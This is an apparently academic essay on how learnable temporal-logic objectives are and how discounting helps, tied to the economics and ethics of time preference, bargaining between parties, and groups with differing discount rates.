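Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learners for LTL objectives, made by combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning algorithms. One task was F goal in the environment just described, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. In the other, the agent had to reach a goal in a grid where ordinary cells could hold it in place for a step and some cells trapped it forever. A trial counted as a success if the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability. For each setting, they repeated the trials until the standard deviation of the estimated success rate was at most 0.01.

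On the first task, Yang and colleagues varied the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. In their most detailed results, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve for each value of p, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. They describe the growth in the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate as exponential. Their theoretical minimum for that rate rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The other learners and the grid gave similar results.

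These experiments illustrate the theorem but could not have proved it, since an untested algorithm might do better. They also show that learning often works. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings so that the learners would converge within the steps allowed, and they could check success because they knew the environment, including the value of p. An owner who doesn't know p cannot tell which curve applies, and so cannot tell whether 100,000 samples were enough.

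### A hazard of zero and a hazard of almost zero

The satisfaction probability would still be sensitive to small errors even if learning took no time or data. Alur and colleagues give an example with one safe state and two actions. The first action has no hazard, and the second has a hazard of δ per step of causing a permanent violation. Always taking the first action satisfies G safe with probability 1, and always taking the second satisfies it with probability 0, for every δ above 0. If the engineer's model swaps the two hazards, the policy that is optimal in the model is the worst one available, even though no probability in the model is off by more than δ.

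In 2003 de Alfaro and colleagues had already called two-valued temporal logic "fragile" for this reason, and they proposed discounting as a remedy. Under a constant hazard h that starts at step 1, the expected value of G_λ safe is

(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λh),

which changes smoothly as h moves away from 0.

| Hazard per step | G safe | G_λ safe, λ = 0.99 | No violation in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
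| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.366 |

The formula also shows how discounting makes the problem learnable. Choosing an action with a hazard of 0.0001 instead of a safe one lowers the discounted value by less than 0.01. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore ignore hazards below about 0.0001, and about 30,000 samples of an action are enough to reveal a larger hazard with a probability of at least 95 per cent. At λ = 0.9999, the learner must detect hazards of about one in a million, which takes about 3 million samples. The number of samples needed keeps growing as λ approaches 1, and the jump returns in the limit.

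Defenders of the undiscounted probability can say that the jump is accurate, because a one-in-a-million hazard at every step, forever, makes a violation certain and a hazard of zero does not. The two hazards look almost the same only to someone who thinks a violation after a million steps is almost as good as none, and the two sides disagree about that judgment of time. The jump can't settle the disagreement, but it shows that anyone maximising P(G safe) needs to know whether a hazard is exactly zero, which measurements alone never establish.

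An owner who is unsure of the hazard could average the score over the possible hazards. Any constant hazard above zero gives a score of 0, so the average for G safe is the owner's probability that the hazard is exactly zero. Suppose the owner starts with that probability at one half and spreads the other half evenly over all hazards between 0 and 1. After 999 safe steps, the probability of a zero hazard has risen to 0.999. If the owner instead puts the other half on a hazard of one in a billion, the same 999 steps leave the probability at practically 0.5. The averaged score no longer jumps when the model changes slightly, but it depends heavily on how the owner first assigned probability to the nonzero hazards, which the data barely test. Under discounting with λ = 0.99, the two starting assumptions would give the reactor almost equal scores, about 0.9999 and 1, because after 999 safe steps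 a hazard large enough to affect the discounted score is unlikely.

### Continuity and impatience

In 2023 Yang and colleagues showed that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable in terms of the number of samples needed. An objective assigns a number to each trace, and it is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. If a program can also compute the value of any trace to any desired accuracy by reading it from the start, the objective is learnable with a finite amount of computation.

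The proof cuts off each trace at step H and gives it the value it would have with some fixed continuation, such as repeating one state and action forever. This changes no value by more than ε. The shortened task has a finite horizon, so an existing algorithm can learn it, and a policy within ε of the best for the shortened task is within a constant multiple of ε of the best for the original. Alur and colleagues used the same kind of cut to prove that discounted LTL is learnable. Yang and colleagues applied their own result to discounted reward machines and to geometric LTL, whose operators expire at random.

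These proofs show that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number may be enormous. The construction treats every history of length H as a separate state. The three-state plant has nine state-action pairs, so with H = 459 there are about 10⁴³⁸ histories. For discounted LTL with a single discount factor, the reward machine of Alur and colleagues avoids this explosion.

Making one step of an otherwise safe trace unsafe lowers the value of G safe from 1 to 0, no matter when the step occurs. Under a continuous objective, the same change lowers the value by at most ε if the step comes after H. So if an early violation lowers the value by more than ε, a late enough one must lower it by less. Someone who adopts a continuous objective for the sake of learnability therefore also adopts a form of impatience, or a deadline after which nothing counts much.

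If a formula is either true or false on each trace, values within one half of each other must be equal, so it is continuous exactly when it is finitary. This agrees with the 2021 theorem. For objectives in general, continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues constructed a learnable objective that is not continuous, but they knew of no objective like it in the literature and conjectured that their condition covers most learnable objectives.

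The result also clarifies what many practical methods for LTL achieve. These methods convert a formula into rewards with adjustable discount factors. When the factors are close enough to 1, a policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the formula. Yang and colleagues showed that one such method's objective is learnable for any fixed discount factors, and noted that the proof extends to other methods. But how close the factors must be to 1 depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the guarantee covers only the discounted objective. The owner can't infer from it that the policy is good for the original formula.

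### Assuming a smallest probability

An owner who wants to keep the undiscounted objective can instead assume more about the environment. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 samples of an action will show any given possible outcome with a probability of 95 per cent, and the learner can treat outcomes it has never seen as impossible. In the two environments above, it would soon know which action to take. Yang and colleagues point to a 2014 algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and others that uses a declared minimum probability to give a PAC guarantee for LTL. Another algorithm from that year uses a known limit on how long the system takes to settle into a steady state.

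These methods show that the infinite horizon prevents learning only when events can be arbitrarily rare. The designer of a randomised protocol knows the smallest probability because they chose the coin's bias. In a chemical plant, assuming a minimum probability of 0.001 per step means assuming that any less likely fault never happens. If a valve fails once in a million steps, the learner will probably never see it fail and will certify the plant as permanently safe.

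The assumed minimum therefore has much the same practical effect as a discount factor, since both let the learner stop looking for rarer events. But the minimum probability is a claim about the plant, so an engineer can defend it with evidence about valves, and a single failure can refute it. Such evidence can't support a discount factor that expresses only how much the owner minds late accidents.

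A learner can also make no assumption and report how much it has established. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm for "eventually" objectives that runs for a set time and then returns a policy with a bound on how far it is from the best one. The bound can be 1, which every policy satisfies, but the owner then at least knows that the data were not enough.

### The value of more data

The preferences behind the two objectives differ when the owner has to decide how much testing to do. Suppose the owner thinks environments A and B are equally likely and knows that p is one in a million. The owner can run tests on a copy of the plant before starting the real one. Without tests, every policy reaches the goal with an average probability of one half. Three million samples would reveal the right action with 95 per cent probability and raise the average to about 0.975.

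Under the specification F_λ goal with λ = 0.99, even the right action scores only about 0.0001, because the goal is a million steps away on average. The tests would raise the expected score by less than 0.00005, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.1 could skip them and still meet its guarantee. That should be acceptable to an owner who has little use for a goal that far off. An owner who wants the plant to reach the goal eventually would gain nearly 0.5 in probability of success from the tests, but the discounted guarantee gives no basis for deciding whether to run them.

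## Whether a later violation is less bad, and who sets the rate

Two owners can agree on every probability in a plant and still disagree about tests whose benefits come only after a million steps. They differ in pure time preference, the practice of giving an event less weight only because it comes later. Economists and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1920s, at first in connection with saving and more recently with pollution and nuclear waste.

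### The case against pure time preference

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save if the nation lasts forever. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones and called discounting them "ethically indefensible", a product of weak imagination.

Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit defended the same view in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space, and that nobody thinks an injury is less serious because the victim lives far away. If each year of delay removes 3 per cent of an event's weight, one death today counts as much as 21 deaths a century from now. They accepted that some things that do matter, such as uncertainty, tend to grow with time, but the link is loose, so they would adjust for those things directly.

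Some regulators already set rules that imply hardly any discounting of later deaths. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that rules on nuclear waste require a very small probability of rupture within the next ten thousand years. Even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths beyond a few hundred years.

The main objection to a zero rate is that it can demand too much of people alive now. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. An owner who maximises P(G safe) faces a similar demand, because even a tiny gain in the chance of permanent safety justifies any delay.

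Another defence of discounting appeals to special relationships. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps a generation may care more about its immediate successors than about people in a thousand years. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers agree so widely on a zero rate partly because they have neglected such reasons. Mogensen also discusses two objections from Parfit. The first is that partiality may justify giving one's own children more benefits, but does not justify inflicting grave harm on strangers. The second is that partiality gives no reason for the weight to keep falling towards zero, because people born in 3000 and in 4000 are equally strangers to us.

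If Parfit's objection about harm is right, partiality is a better reason to discount "eventually deliver" than to discount "never explode". An owner may favour this decade's customers over later ones, but that does not entitle the owner to leave later neighbours with a leaking tank.

### Why equal weight for every date causes trouble

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, took no moral position on discounting. Koopmans proved that simple conditions on a utility function for infinite consumption streams imply impatience for broad classes of streams. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored what several other sets of conditions imply.

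A short argument shows where the conflict comes from. Let xₙ be the trace whose only delivery is at step n, and suppose an assignment of values to traces meets three conditions.

1. Equal treatment: moving a delivery to another date changes nothing, so every xₙ has the same value as x₀.
2. Continuity, the condition that made objectives learnable: as n grows, xₙ agrees for longer and longer with the trace that never delivers, so the values of the xₙ approach the value of never delivering.
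3. Sensitivity: delivering once, at step 0, is better than never delivering.

The first two conditions, equal treatment and continuity, make x₀ exactly as good as never delivering, which contradicts the third, sensitivity. Discounting violates equal treatment. The formula F delivered satisfies equal treatment and is sensitive to that single delivery, but it violates continuity. GF delivered violates sensitivity because it gives a single delivery no value.

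In this argument, two traces are closer the longer they agree. Diamond also considered a different measure, the largest difference in any one period. By that measure xₙ never gets closer to the trace without deliveries, so the argument fails. But if the basic facts in a trace are either true or false, any two different traces are equally far apart by that measure, so requiring continuity doesn't restrict how traces are valued.

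Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired technical gaps in Koopmans' work and gave conditions that hold exactly when someone maximises a discounted sum of utilities. Three of them are especially useful for distinguishing criteria for temporal logic. The first requires that the first period can affect which stream of consumption is better. Stationarity means that if two streams have the same first period, deleting it does not change which is better. Tail robustness means, roughly, that a sufficiently remote future does not change a preference. The theorem assumes that consumption varies continuously, and true-or-false facts do not, but one can still check whether a criterion meets the conditions.

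| Value of a trace | First step can matter | Stationarity | Tail robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | yes | no | no |
| GF p | no | yes | no |
| G_λ safe | yes | no | yes |
| Discounted count of safe steps | yes | yes | yes |

G safe fails stationarity because any two traces that begin with an explosion score 0, even if one would score higher than the other with the explosion removed. The discounted formula G_λ safe fails for the same reason. Only under the discounted count does safety after an explosion still affect the score.

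HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* interprets sensitivity as an ethical condition, without which a planner could starve the first generation to death in return for tiny gains to every later one. It concludes that a planner must either discount or count all generations equally, in which case no single generation matters. G safe is another option, since it treats all dates alike, yet a single violation at any date makes the formula false.

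Economists who want to keep equal weights have usually given up ranking every pair of streams. A paper by Koopmans in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* credits Ramsey with this approach. Ramsey measured how far each year's enjoyment falls short of "bliss", the highest obtainable rate, and minimised the total shortfall over all time. The total is finite only on paths that reach bliss or approach it fast enough, so the method excludes all other paths. Applied to a plant, it would count missed deliveries. It could compare a plant that misses ten deliveries with one that misses a thousand, but not a plant that misses every tenth delivery with one that misses every second delivery, because both have an infinite shortfall.

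A participant in the same study week replied that the problem with a zero rate depends on when time starts. If the economy had always existed and planners summed utility over the whole past as well as the future, a positive rate would also make the sum infinite, because it gives ever larger weights to earlier dates.

### Neglecting the far future and neglecting every finite period

In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) looked for a complete ranking of utility streams that neglects neither the present nor the distant future. A criterion is a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change to either stream can reverse their order. It is a "dictatorship of the future" if changes limited to a finite initial period never affect the ranking.

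Every discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present, meaning that when two scores differ, there is a date after which no change in outcomes can reverse their ranking. Suppose λ = 0.99, the maximum score is 1, and two plants' discounted delivery scores differ by 0.01. The steps from 528 onward carry less than half a per cent of the total weight, so the ranking would stay the same even if the better plant stopped delivering at step 528 and the other delivered at every step from then on. A λ closer to 1 moves this date later but does not remove it.

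GF p and FG p are at the opposite extreme, because they don't depend on any finite prefix. FG p is one of the criteria Chichilnisky rejects as dictatorships of the future. It is the limit inferior of a stream of zeros and ones, so its value is 1 if the stream is eventually always 1, and 0 otherwise. The same objection applies to the long-run average, which Kazemi and colleagues used for learning.

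G safe passes both tests. On a stream with 1 for each safe step and 0 for each unsafe one, it takes the lowest value. Chichilnisky associates this rule with John Rawls, since it judges a society by its worst-off generation, but rejects it because it ignores improvements for everyone who is not worst off. That objection does not apply if the first explosion ends everything, because nobody is left to benefit from later improvements. It matters for a plant that people rebuild after an explosion, since G safe stays at 0 even if they prevent the next one.

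Chichilnisky's proposal adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the long run, such as the long-run average. The combined score is sensitive to both the near and the distant future, and Chichilnisky proves that, under regularity conditions, all rankings that pass her tests have this form. With equal weight on the two parts and λ = 0.99, a plant that delivers at every step up to 1,000 and then stops forever scores just under 0.5, because its long-run average is 0. A plant that delivers nothing for 1,000 steps and then delivers forever scores just over 0.5.

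This mixture may have no best policy. Suppose a plant delivers half a batch per step, and an overhaul stops it for 100 steps but lets it deliver a full batch per step afterwards. Starting the overhaul now gives a discounted part of 0.366 and a long-run average of 1, for a total of 0.683. Never overhauling gives 0.5 for both parts, so the total is also 0.5. Each step of delay before the overhaul raises the discounted part and leaves the long-run average at 1, so waiting one more step is always better, and the total approaches 0.75 without reaching it.

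### Reasons that belong in the model of the world

Many reasons for giving a distant violation less weight, such as the risk that the authorities close the plant, don't depend on valuing later people less. These reasons belong in the transition probabilities.

Suppose that each year a reactor overheats with probability h, retires permanently with probability 0.02, and otherwise keeps running. If a retired reactor is harmless, the probability that the reactor never overheats is 0.02/(0.02 + h). This is 0.667 for a hazard of 1 per cent a year and 0.995 for a hazard of 0.01 per cent, whereas both reactors scored 0 without retirement. Real reactors do retire, and including this in the model separates the two while the utility remains the undiscounted probability of G safe.

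The numbers are close to those from discounting at 2 per cent a year, because a discount factor works like a randomly drawn deadline. But the agent's incentives differ, because its actions may well change the chance of retirement and can't change a discount factor that is part of the utility. Under G safe, the agent gains by retiring the plant early, and under F delivered, it gains by preventing anyone from closing the plant before the delivery. A fixed λ hides the separate question of whether the second incentive is acceptable.

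**People may not survive to suffer from a later violation.** Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would sweep away a nation's savings, and called the possibility of wars and earthquakes the most serious factor the theory had left out. If an unrelated disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, the probability that people are still alive to suffer from a leak in year 100 is 0.905. Whether a leak after everyone has died violates G safe depends on the definition of "safe". It does if "safe" means that the tank is intact, but not if it means that the tank harms nobody. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) similarly start from equal treatment and derive an objective that allows for an uncertain future population.

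**Someone may repair the fault first.** If engineers have a 2 per cent chance each year of finding a permanent fix, a fault due in a century has about a 13 per cent chance of occurring. Another fault, such as the extinction of a species, may have no remedy, and then no reduction is due. A single discount factor would treat the two alike.

**Money can earn interest.** Ramsey distinguished a discount rate for money from one for well-being. Someone who can lend at 3 per cent must value £1 now and £1.03 next year equally, even if they care equally about both years. At that rate, £1 million would grow to about £19 million in a century, so setting money aside for a later repair may be better than making the repair now. The model should include the fund, its returns and the risk that someone spends it on something else.

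Once these facts are in the model, discounting the utility for the same reasons counts them twice. If the transition probabilities include a 2 per cent yearly chance of retirement and the utility is also discounted by 2 per cent a year, an event in year 100 has an effective weight of 0.018 instead of 0.133. The utility should include only the weight an owner would give the event if it were certain to happen and certain to affect someone. That weight includes any partiality towards nearer generations and any plain impatience.

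### How much the rate decides

Small differences in the rate become large over a century and enormous over a millennium.

| Weight lost per year | Factor per year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.737 | 0.048 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A repair that brings its benefit next year is worth nearly the same at all three rates. But if a waste tank might leak in a century, an owner who discounts at 0.1 per cent would pay 19 times as much to prevent the leak as one who discounts at 3 per cent.

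The rate of time preference set by a per-step factor λ depends on how long a step lasts. With λ = 0.99, an event loses half its weight after 69 steps, which could be 69 seconds or 69 years. For an event to lose 1 per cent of its weight per year, a controller that acts once a second needs a factor of about 0.9999999997. Engineers can change the preference by accident if they upgrade the controller to ten actions a second and leave λ at 0.99, since the weight of an event one minute away then falls from 0.55 to 0.002. Undiscounted LTL formulas without the next operator X avoid this problem because repeating a state does not change whether they hold. A deadline of 100 steps does not avoid it, because the time allowed still depends on the step length.

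In reinforcement learning, engineers often choose the discount factor λ for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. Discount factors close to 1 can slow learning, so engineers are tempted to lower them. Lowering λ from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the weight of an event 1,000 steps away by a factor of about 8,500, which few owners would consider a purely technical change.

Governments have debated more openly how to choose the rate. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes two competing principles. Under one, a democratic government should discount as its citizens do in their private decisions. Under the other, public investments should earn as much as private ones, so the market should set the rate. The second principle concerns returns on money, which a model of the world can include, and doesn't determine how bad a late explosion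 is.

Cowen and Parfit answered the democratic principle by distinguishing whether a government may override impatient voters from whether those voters are right to be impatient. Voters cannot settle the second question by counting their own votes. The people a late violation would harm also have no vote yet.

Ramsey seems to have treated private and public discounting differently. In an after-dinner talk some years before the paper on saving, Ramsey was quite willing to discount the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing a personal rate in the talk and discussing the rate for society in the paper. An owner can likewise be impatient about profits and still accept a zero discount rate for harm to the neighbours.

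### Keeping to a plan

A ranking of plans is time-consistent if the plan that is best today is still best later, provided nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose an operator must choose at step 10 between shipping a batch immediately, with a 0.5 chance of success, and testing it first and shipping at step 12, with a 0.7 chance. The operator evaluates both options at step 0 and again at step 10.

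| Rule | Ship or test, seen from step 0 | Ship or test, seen from step 10 | Keeps to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.5 or 0.7 | yes |
| 0.99 per step | 0.452 or 0.620 | 0.500 or 0.686 | yes |
| 1/(i + 1), with i counted from now | 0.045 or 0.054 | 0.500 or 0.233 | no |
| 1/(i + 1), with i counted from step 0 | 0.045 or 0.054 | 0.045 or 0.054 | yes |
| Success by step 11 | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 | yes |
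| Success within the next ten steps | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 or 0.7 | no |

Under exponential discounting, moving the evaluation from step 0 to step 10 divides the values of testing and shipping by the same factor, 0.99¹⁰, so their order stays the same. Under the discount function 1/(i + 1), the order can reverse, because the function falls steeply at first and then flattens. Evaluated from step 0, waiting from step 10 to step 12 lowers the weight only from 1/11 to 1/13, so the operator plans to test. Evaluated at step 10, the same wait lowers the weight from 1 to 1/3, so the operator ships.

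Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that if people used a higher discount rate for the next fifty years and a lower one after that, they would compare 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate, while the people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. He concluded that only a constant rate fits the assumption that successive generations share the same preferences. But people don't seem to discount at a constant rate. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, cites experiments in which people discount less between one period and the next when both are further away.

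The table also shows that 1/(i + 1) is harmless when the count always starts at step 0. Counting this way is natural if an owner does not know a system's chance of lasting another year and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average chance of lasting i years is then 1/(i + 1). A system that has already lasted ten years is probably durable, and an owner who takes this into account at year 10 gets the same weights as counting from step 0, up to a common factor. The rate falls because the owner learns about the system, so there is no change of mind.

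*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2015) distinguishes time consistency from time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same when all dates shift by the same amount. A fixed deadline satisfies only consistency, because a two-step delay matters differently at step 9 than at step 90. A rolling window satisfies only invariance. Exponentially discounting a stream of rewards satisfies both, which is the best argument for making the discount exponential.

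An undiscounted satisfaction probability is always consistent over time, because the utility belongs to the whole trace and does not change when the owner evaluates it later. It can still guide the owner badly. After one explosion, P(G safe) is zero whatever the owner does, so an owner who keeps to it has no reason to prevent a second. Restarting the formula after a repair would provide a reason, but it would also change the objective.

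### A bargain between two parties

So far we have assumed that a single owner chooses the rate. Policies for shared systems often need the agreement of several parties, and one party's rate then affects everyone. davidad's early plan for safe AI included a "bargaining solver" that computes each stakeholder's utility for each policy and selects a compromise such that no other policy would be better for every stakeholder.

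John Nash's bargaining rule is a standard way to choose such compromises. It picks the plan that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement utilities, which are what they get if the talks fail. In this example, both disagreement utilities are 0, party 1's utility is P(G safe), and party 2's is P(F goal).

| | Plan Now | Plan Later |
|---|---|---|
| P(G safe) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
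| P(F goal) | 1, in year 1 | 0.99, in year 100 |
| Nash product, no discounting | 0.900 | 0.941 |
| Nash product, party 2 discounts at 0.97 a year | 0.873 | 0.045 |

Without discounting, waiting wins because party 1 gains five percentage points and party 2 gives up only one. If party 2 discounts, Plan Now wins by a factor of almost 20, and party 1 faces twice the risk of a violation. Letting the parties choose between the plans by lottery changes neither result.

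A rate much lower than 3 per cent, such as 0.1 per cent, also reverses the outcome. The products are equal when party 2's yearly factor is about 0.99956, so Plan Now wins if party 2's weight falls by more than about 0.044 per cent a year.

Discounting changes party 2's preferences, not just the units of its utility. A change of units would not matter in Nash's rule. If party 2 multiplied every utility by 10, both products would rise tenfold and their order would stay the same. But discounting multiplies party 2's utility for Plan Now by 0.97 and for Plan Later by 0.048, which no single change of units can do. Without discounting, party 2 is indifferent between Plan Later and a 99 per cent chance of Plan Now, but with discounting it would give up Plan Later for a less than 5 per cent chance of Plan Now.

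Party 2 could also falsely claim to discount. It would then get Plan Now, which it slightly prefers, and party 1 would be worse off. Claims of impatience are hard for the other party to check, which is another reason to put as much of the case for discounting as possible in the model of the world, where evidence can settle it.

The disagreement utilities are equally suspect. A score of 0 for party 1 means that a violation is certain if the talks fail, perhaps because a careless competitor would then build the plant. If instead nobody built anything after the talks failed, P(G safe) would be 1, and party 1 would refuse both plans.

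### Groups with different discount rates

Adding the parties' utilities is an alternative to bargaining, but it can make their joint choices inconsistent over time when their discount rates differ. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple who choose by adding their utilities, Constantine with a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience with 0.8. Ten units today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 today. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. When the day arrives, they switch to the 10, although each of them alone would choose consistently.

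The couple's joint factor changes because influence shifts to the more patient partner. It is 0.65 for the first day, about 0.68 for the second and close to 0.8 after ten days, as Constantine's part of the total shrinks faster than the other partner's. With yearly factors of 0.97 and 0.99 and equal weights at the start, the more patient party has 88 per cent of the influence over events in year 100. Ramsey found a similar result for markets. If families that last forever have different discount rates, society ends up with two classes, the thrifty in bliss and the improvident at subsistence.

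If the discount factors of a large group's members are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of an event at delay i is again 1/(i + 1), as Jackson and Yariv show. The group is then inconsistent in the same way as the operator who counted from now.

Jackson and Yariv prove that if members differ at all in their time preferences, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences and does not simply follow one member is time-inconsistent. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports experiments in which subjects acted as planners for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

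The published version of the theory, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also shows that non-dictatorial voting produces intransitive decisions. For example, suppose three owners vote on schedules for delivering units at steps 0, 1 and 2.

| Schedule | Units at steps 0, 1, 2 | Value at λ = 0.2 | Value at λ = 0.6 | Value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 0, 25 | 9.0 | 17.0 | 33 |
| Y | 0, 30, 0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 30 |
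| Z | 0, 23, 11 | 5.0 | 17.8 | 34 |

X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The owner with the middle discount factor doesn't decide it.

Millner and Heal's distinction suggests a way to keep consistency. Constantine and Patience could agree on day 0 to keep using the day-0 weights. On day 1 they would compare 13 with 13.35, as planned, and wait. Their joint preferences would no longer be time-invariant, since they would depend on how long ago the agreement began. Constantine would also have to accept a shrinking say, and might want to renegotiate because restarting the count would give them an equal say again.

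For a learning agent, this solution has a cost in memory. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the result in its title. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Suppose two parties have rewards r₁ and r₂ and discount factors λ₁ and λ₂. Their joint reward at step t is worth

λ₁ᵗ r₁ + λ₂ᵗ r₂ = λ₁ᵗ × (r₁ + (λ₂/λ₁)ᵗ r₂).

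An agent that discounts at λ₁ must therefore maximise the expression in brackets, in which party 2's weight changes at every step. Because that weight depends on the time since the agreement, the agent must keep track of this time as well as the current state. A similar growing ratio is why mixing discount factors within one formula of discounted LTL required unlimited memory.

The ratio stays at 1 if both parties use the same discount factor, as they do when neither discounts. Without discounting, a party who values P(G safe) and one who values P(F goal) can add their probabilities with any fixed weights, though they still have to agree on the weights. The agent then needs to track the states of the two automata but not the time.
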